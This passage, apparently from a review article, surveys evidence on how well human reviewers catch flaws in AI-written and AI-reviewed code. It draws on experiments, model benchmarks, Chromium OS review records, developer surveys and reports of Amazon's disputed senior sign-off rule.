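| Passed the visible functional tests but failed on security | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ran out of time | 5 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

These differences are far too small to show an effect. The participants' comments are more informative. They said they understood little about the databases and vulnerabilities involved, so they relied on the assistant and hardly checked its output. Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelancers for the main experiment, but to split them by experience only when analysing their opinions of the assistant. The experiment is therefore not designed to show whether the assistant improves experts' patches less than novices'.

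*Enabling Secure Coding*, by Amburi, Espinha Gasiba and colleagues, describes a March 2025 workshop where 18 industry developers tried out a training website. In each of three exercises, they had to mark suspected vulnerabilities on their own before discussing them with GPT-4o-mini. They then revised their comments and repaired the code. In a survey afterwards, 5 of the 7 less experienced developers said they were very likely to use AI in code reviews, compared with 4 of the 11 more experienced ones. Four of the 7 less experienced developers and 5 of the 11 more experienced ones rated the chatbot's feedback good or very good. These are opinions from a very small group that had just had two days of security training. They don't show whether the chatbot helped either group catch more flaws, and there was no comparison group without it.

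### What current models find unaided

All these trials used models that are now outdated. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) measured how well newer models find bugs without human help. They collected 1,000 changes to public software projects, each of which introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. A model received the whole codebase as it stood at the time and reviewed the change without being told it contained a bug.

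The best model, Claude Opus 5, included the known bug among its first five reports in 71.9% of cases. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. Opus 5 took about ten minutes and cost $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was adopted and 64.2% of those that people had noticed only afterwards.

Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the model together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. This is an upper limit, not a trial result. The bugs were chosen so that human reviewers had originally caught half of them, and the model found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. Reviewers with an assistant would reach the combined figure only if they still found everything they found without one and accepted every correct report. The experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt the first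 condition.

Newer models did very well on a much easier task. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026), six small, cheap models judged short Python and Java functions against written requirements. When they also had to explain any fault and propose a fix, they accepted 0.8% of the faulty functions and rejected 5.9% of the correct ones. If 20 of 1,000 functions were faulty, models with these rates would catch nearly all 20 and raise about 58 false alarms, so about one report in four would be correct. The human reviewers in the earlier example caught 9, and about one in twelve of their reports was correct.

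Changes to large programs are harder to review because nobody has written down everything the code must do. The models in Yang and colleagues' experiment performed up to 25.5% worse on two large private codebases at one company than on the public projects. About a fifth of the drop occurred because only 22.8% of the private bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% of the public ones. To find the others, a reviewer had to know the project, check other files or run the program.

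### Telling true reports from false ones

A reviewer with an AI assistant has to judge each report on the assistant's list and notice flaws the list omits. The next table uses invented figures to show how each skill affects the result. In this example, the assistant lists 70 of 100 flaws.

| Reviewer | True reports accepted | Unlisted flaws found | Flaws caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 90% | 10% | 66 |
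| Judges reports perfectly | 100% | 10% | 73 |
| Good at finding unlisted flaws | 90% | 40% | 75 |
| Good at finding them, but distrusts the assistant | 50% | 40% | 47 |

With an assistant this good, an expert who dismisses half of its true reports catches fewer flaws than a novice who accepts most of them. But accepting every report also means accepting any that are wrong or trivial. Claude Opus 5 made about six reports per change in the public projects. Yang and colleagues checked only whether one of them described the known bug, so the others could be real faults, trivial complaints or mistakes.

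A false report can also lead a team to damage working code. When the models in Farrag's experiment rejected a function that was correct, 29% of their proposed fixes failed the tests or did not run. That figure comes from only 121 fixes, and the true rate could be from about 14% to 44%.

It isn't always obvious which reports are false. Farrag began with 424 supposedly correct functions that had passed the strongest public tests available. The models flagged many of them as faulty, so Farrag looked for inputs that would show whether they were. At least 79 of the 424 were faulty, often only on unusual inputs such as very large numbers. A reviewer who dismissed the models' reports on these functions because the tests had passed would have been wrong. Whether such a fault matters depends on how people will use the program, and judging that requires knowledge of the subject or the users.

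Some flaws that an assistant reports are easy to check without domain knowledge. Claude Haiku traced a function for finding the greatest common divisor of 35 and 21, and showed that it would keep calling itself with the same two numbers. Any programmer can confirm this by running the function on those numbers. In the reports example, an assistant could suggest requesting `../reports-private/salaries.txt`, and a reviewer who knew nothing about path traversal could create the neighbouring folder and try the request. Running the program can't confirm that MD5 is unsuitable for passwords, because the program behaves correctly on every input. The reviewer has to know why MD5 is unsuitable, look it up, or take the assistant's word for it.

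The trials offer only indirect evidence that reviewers need domain knowledge to judge an assistant's reports. Biolo and colleagues' participants said they trusted the assistant because they did not understand the vulnerabilities. But the OpenAI contractors deleted some invented faults with ordinary programming experience, and invented details misled even some of Basque and colleagues' experts. None of the trials compared how many mistakes trained and untrained reviewers made on the same mix of true and false reports.

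### Noticing what the assistant left out

Reviewers seem to be worse at adding issues to an AI's list than at correcting it. McAleese and colleagues' contractors added comments less often than they deleted or kept them, and the reviewers who started from ChatGPT's review found few planted issues beyond those it listed. Both results could come from inattention, since a long list can give the impression that the search is already done. If so, reviewing the code before seeing the list would help more than a training course would.

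The flaws that current models miss suggest what knowledge would be useful to a reviewer. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the odds that a model caught a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the changed lines. Models also did worse on large changes, and descriptions or comments by the code's authors misled some of them. Human reviewers did relatively better on problems that would make the code hard to maintain, and worse on severe bugs.

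A reviewer who knows the project well may therefore add more to a model's review than one who has taken a general security course. The model's training data probably covers every well-known kind of attack, but it may not include the project's own rules, such as one that staff in one department must never see another's salaries. Security training still helps a reviewer recognise why breaking such a rule is dangerous. This is an inference from the kinds of bug that models miss, because Yang and colleagues did not compare reviewers with different knowledge.

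A team can also give the assistant some of that knowledge, for instance by writing down which folders are private and who may read them, though someone still has to know which facts are worth writing down. Yang and colleagues recommend supplying models with knowledge about the codebase, especially for large private projects.

### Checking what a proof claims

For some code, a computer can check a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property for every input the statement covers. Writing these proofs used to take a great deal of work. Verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years. AI models can now write some of these proofs.

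When a computer has already checked that code satisfies a property, the reviewer has to decide whether the property is the right one instead of searching the code for violations. Suppose a model proves that the function in the reports example opens only files whose paths begin with `/srv/reports`. The proof is valid, but the function still opens the salaries file in the neighbouring folder. The property should be that the function opens only files inside the `/srv/reports` folder. Noticing the difference takes the same knowledge as noticing the missing slash in the code.

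A correct property can also be narrower than it sounds. For example, a proof might show that a library cannot crash with a memory error, but only in programs that do one thing at a time and on inputs up to a set size. The proof would not cover faults unrelated to memory, such as showing a file to the wrong person. A reviewer has to know which of these gaps could matter in the team's use of the library.

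The property is often much shorter than the code, so a specialist may have time to check it even when reading the whole program is impractical. If a programmer changes the code, the model must produce a new proof, but the specialist needs to reread the property only if it has also changed or the program has a new use.

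## What project records and surveys of working teams show

In the experiments, people usually spent an hour or two reviewing code that researchers had chosen. Project records cover ordinary reviews and sometimes show, years later, what a reviewer missed. But teams don't assign reviewers to changes at random, so differences between reviewers in these records can have many causes.

### Chromium OS reviews that caught or missed a vulnerability

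*Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews in which somebody caught a vulnerability with 374 in which reviewers approved a change that contained one. All the reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's laptop operating system.

This is a case-control study, a design common in medicine. Medical researchers start with people who are already ill, find similar people who are not, and look back for differences between them. Here the outcome is whether the review caught the vulnerability.

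To find the catches, Paul and colleagues searched the comments in 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 words such as "overflow", "race" and "exploit". They discarded the clearly irrelevant comments and inspected the remaining 1,337 alongside the code. A comment counted as a catch only if the code also looked vulnerable to the researchers and the code's author either admitted the problem or made the recommended change. To find the misses, they took 239 vulnerabilities that got past review and that the project later fixed. They traced the faulty lines through the project's history to the changes that introduced them, and then to the reviews that approved those changes.

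The two totals do not imply a detection rate of 58%, because the two searches probably found different shares of all catches and misses, and neither total includes vulnerabilities that nobody has discovered yet. An odds ratio can still be accurate in this situation. Suppose that reviewers who know a file catch 120 of 200 flaws and reviewers who don't know it catch 80 of 200. The odds ratio is 2.25. If the researchers find half of the catches but only a quarter of the misses, they will have 60 catches and 20 misses from the first group and 40 catches and 30 misses from the second. The detection rates would then appear to be 75% and 57% instead of 60% and 40%, but the odds ratio would still be 2.25. This works only if each search is equally thorough for both groups of reviewers.

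The table shows how some types of flaw were divided between the catches and the misses.

| Type of flaw | Caught | Missed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 100% |
| Failing to release a resource | 71 | 4 | 95% |
| Poor coordination of simultaneous operations | 182 | 23 | 89% |
| Wrong calculation, for example of a size | 65 | 17 | 79% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 12% |
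| Faulty input validation | 9 | 72 | 11% |
| Using a resource after releasing it | 3 | 62 | 5% |

Paul and colleagues conclude that reviewers tend to catch flaws they can see in a few lines and miss those that require running the program or understanding more of it. The missing check on vacation days, which most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers overlooked, was also a fault in input validation. A reviewer can learn in a minute that `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits, is dangerous, but can't use a rule like that to determine whether another part of a large program still uses an object after this line has released it.

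The search method probably exaggerates the contrast. The search words included "strcpy" and "race", so the search was especially good at finding cases where reviewers caught those types of flaw. And if reviewers miss a dangerous function but it never causes trouble, it may never be reported as a vulnerability.

### Knowing the file or having done many reviews

Paul and colleagues then used logistic regression to find which features of a review were associated with catching a flaw. An odds ratio above 1 means a catch was more likely.

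| Feature of the review | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The change fixes a bug | 4.55 |
| Reviewer's share of the file's past reviews | 1.83 |
| Each additional reviewer | 1.04 (not significant) |
| Each earlier review between the same author and reviewer | 1.01 |
| Each review of any file that the reviewer had done before | 0.99 |
| Each additional directory that the change affects | 0.76 |

The model let the effects of some features vary over their range, so these ratios are only rough summaries. The reviewer's share of past reviews runs from 0 to 1, so the ratio of 1.83 compares someone who took part in all of a file's earlier reviews with someone who took part in none. If the detection rate were 40% for someone who took part in none, it would be about 47% for someone who took part in half and 55% for someone who took part in all. People who keep reviewing the same file probably know how it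 works and what has gone wrong in it before, which a general course can't teach them. They may also feel more responsible for it.

General reviewing experience, by contrast, was associated with lower odds of a catch. The odds ratio was 0.99 for each past review, and some reviewers had done several hundred. A hundred additional reviews would multiply the odds by 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. This estimate is very sensitive to rounding, since 0.985 and 0.995 both round to 0.99 but would give 0.22 and 0.61.

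Paul and colleagues offer three explanations for the misses: frequent reviewers may tire and become less careful, they may have less time for each review, or finding vulnerabilities may take a special skill that ordinary reviewing doesn't develop. Teams may also give their busiest reviewers the hardest changes, in which case the reviewers' experience would not be causing the misses.

The bug-fix result looks like an effect of attention. With its odds ratio of 4.55, a detection rate of 40% would rise to 75%. Paul and colleagues think reviewers take extra care when they know that a change fixes a bug, and suggest that software could label risky changes "security critical" to prompt the same care elsewhere. They also mention an analysis by Munaiah and colleagues of Chromium, Google's browser project, in which reviewers were less inquisitive in discussions where they missed a vulnerability.

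The size of the change also mattered. By the same arithmetic, spreading a change over five directories instead of one would lower the detection rate from 40% to about 18%. Reviewers caught more vulnerabilities in longer reviews, but those reviews may have been longer because the author has to fix any vulnerability found before the review can end.

### Why riskier code has more reviewers

The number of reviewers made no detectable difference in Chromium OS, although several independent reviewers should catch more flaws than one. *Large-Scale Analysis of Modern Code Review Practices and Software Security* (Thompson, 2017) summarises an analysis of the Chromium browser by Meneely and colleagues, which found that files that later needed a fix for a publicly listed vulnerability had previously had more reviews and more reviewers than other files. This seems to suggest that additional reviewers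 do harm, but fewer of the people involved with those files had security experience. Thompson suggests that there may have been a bystander effect, in which each reviewer relies on the others to look carefully.

Thompson's own analysis of 2,881 projects on GitHub, a website that hosts code, suggests that review helps. It counted a pull request as unreviewed if its author merged it without a comment from anyone else. A machine-learning model estimated how many of the projects' 464,280 reported issues were security bugs. Ten more unreviewed pull requests were associated with 1.7% more security bugs, after adjusting for the total number of pull requests, the size and age of the project, and several other differences. This effect is tiny for most projects. The median project had only two unreviewed pull requests, so reviewing both would be associated with about 0.3% fewer security bugs. The number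 of people who commented on a typical pull request had no detectable relation to security bugs.

These results can all be true if teams assign more reviewers to riskier code. Suppose a password file has 10 flaws and three reviewers, while a page layout file has 2 flaws and one reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches 20% of the flaws, 5.1 will remain in the password file (10 × 0.8³) and 1.6 in the layout file. Someone comparing the two files might conclude that extra reviewers are useless or harmful, but with only one reviewer, the password file would have kept 8 flaws.

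Paul and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing only changes that contained a vulnerability. However, teams may assign more reviewers to changes whose flaws are harder to see, which could hide a real benefit of adding reviewers. Thompson's comparison may instead overstate the benefit of review, because careless teams may both skip reviews and write worse code.

To get closer to cause and effect, Thompson compared 144 projects that had suddenly started reviewing many more changes with 1,576 that reviewed few throughout. In the first group, reviewers had looked at less than a quarter of changes before a certain date and at least half afterwards. The increase in review seemed to reduce security bugs in projects that already had many, but the total number of reported issues rose. A growing project might well adopt code review and attract more bug reports at the same time. The comparison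 did not measure what the reviewers knew.

The reviews in these analyses predate AI-written code, and nobody appears to have published a similar analysis that links reviewers' experience to later faults in AI-written changes. Such an analysis would require records of which changes AI wrote, who approved them, and which caused faults, and most companies probably lack these records. Kerner reports that only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach users, and 24% said theirs track no code review metrics.

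### What developers say about their own checking

The LeadDev survey had 377 respondents in the US and Europe, of whom 325 finished it. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. While 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before adopting it, only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests, which would not reveal a subtle flaw.

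People's confidence is a poor measure of what they catch, as Basili and Selby's overconfident professionals showed. The confident 26% may be wrong, and some of the others may catch as many flaws in AI-written code as in human code. CodeRabbit also benefits commercially if people believe that human reviewers can't cope.

In other answers, 68% of respondents said reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change will affect the rest of the system, which depends on knowing that particular system.

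*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a more alarming survey by Undo, which sells debugging tools. Undo surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organisation had had an incident or outage in the previous six months linked to its use of AI coding tools. The leaders also reported that 35% of AI-written code reaches users before engineers fully understand it. The 35% is probably a guess, since managers have no easy way to measure understanding. It is also hard to know whether 35% is unusually high without a comparable figure for human-written code.

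Experience may affect how often people check AI-written code even if it doesn't affect how much they distrust it. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who do "vibe coding", asking an AI model for a program, judging it mainly by running it, and prompting again if something is wrong. A third were professional developers, a third were novices, and a third had no programming training. The three groups rated the quality of AI-written code similarly. But about 45% of the professionals said they always check it before use, and the only people who said they never check it were in the untrained group. People without training were also more likely to give up on debugging because they couldn't understand the code.

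These differences between the groups disappeared when Fawzy and colleagues adjusted for how long and how heavily people had used vibe coding and how much they coded without it. People who did more coding without AI also checked AI-written code more often. Much of the difference between the groups was in recent practice, so the adjustment doesn't show that experience is irrelevant. Nearly half of the untrained people never coded without AI, while about half of the professionals coded without it for at least 11 hours a week. The group labels were also unreliable. Of the 96 people the researchers could match to an earlier questionnaire, 25 had put themselves in a different group four weeks before.

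Shen and Tamkin's experiment gives some support to the idea that developers should keep writing some code themselves, because people who learned a new library without an assistant were better at explaining errors afterwards. But the survey's link between writing code and checking it could also arise because people who like reading code do more of both. The survey also did not test whether those who always check catch more flaws.

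### Novices and veterans disagree about AI

Developers with different amounts of experience disagree about whether AI makes their own code more secure. *My Code Is Less Secure with Gen AI* (Kudriavtseva, Hotak and Gadyatskaya, 2025) asked 105 developers in mid-2024 to rate their proficiency in writing secure code with and without AI tools. The table shows three of the six experience groups.

| Experience | "Beginner" without AI | "Beginner" with AI | "Advanced" without AI | "Advanced" with AI |
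|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students and learners | 47% | 35% | 0% | 23% |
| 3 to 5 years | 13% | 21% | 28% | 28% |
| More than 10 years | 0% | 50% | 70% | 10% |

Half of the most experienced developers rated themselves as beginners when using AI, but that group may have had only about ten people, since every percentage reported for it is a multiple of ten. Across the whole sample, 20% rated themselves higher with AI than without it, 24% lower, and 56% the same.

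Kudriavtseva and colleagues report a correlation of 0.94 between years of experience and self-rated proficiency without AI, and take this as a sign that the ratings are reasonably objective. For self-rated proficiency with AI, the correlation was −0.03. Both figures can be reproduced from the average ratings of the six experience groups, so they leave out the variation among the 105 individuals. A close match with years of experience also doesn't show that the ratings reflect skill. Jost and colleagues inspected developers' code and found that its security was only weakly related to years of programming.

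Kudriavtseva and colleagues suggest that senior developers know more about the flaws in AI-written code, and that juniors overestimate themselves because they know less. But both groups could be judging themselves accurately, since in Basque and colleagues' trial of reverse engineering, an assistant helped novices a great deal and experts hardly at all. The survey doesn't show which explanation is right because nobody examined the respondents' code.

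Senior developers' distrust did not clearly lead them to check more. Among developers with at least six years' experience, 39% said they spend more time on security reviews of AI-written code than of their own code, compared with 47% of those with two years or less. The difference between experience groups was not statistically significant.

### Amazon's disputed approval rule

A company could try to use its senior staff's experience by making them approve AI-assisted changes, as Amazon reportedly did in March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company's retail website had suffered four high-severity incidents in one week. In one of them, shoppers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted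 changes by junior and mid-level engineers.

Amazon called reports of new approval requirements false. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

Internal documents suggest the company was more worried than its statement implies. Roytburg cites a CNBC report that Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. The *Financial Times* found that an early version of a meeting document listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in the incidents, and that someone removed this before the meeting. It is therefore unclear whether a formal approval rule ever existed, and no results are public.

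The reported rule, if it existed, selected reviewers by seniority. The Chromium OS records give more support to selecting reviewers who know the file. To prevent the wiki incident, a reviewer would have needed to know that the advice was out of date, and a senior engineer from another team might not have known that.

Such a rule would also concentrate the work on a few people. If a team has two senior engineers and eight others who each make five AI-assisted changes a week, each senior engineer would have to review 20 changes a week on top of their own work. This could cause the fatigue that Paul and colleagues suspect. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that companies should sort changes by how much damage they could do, regardless of who wrote them. Changes to payments or access rules, for example, would go to an engineer who owns that area. His approach fits the Chromium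 OS results better, although his company would profit from reviewing the remaining changes.

A fall in outages after such a rule would by itself be weak evidence that the rule worked, because companies tend to introduce such rules after unusually bad weeks, and the following weeks would probably be better anyway. To measure the effect, a company could introduce the rule in a randomly chosen half of its teams and compare their later faults with those of the other half.
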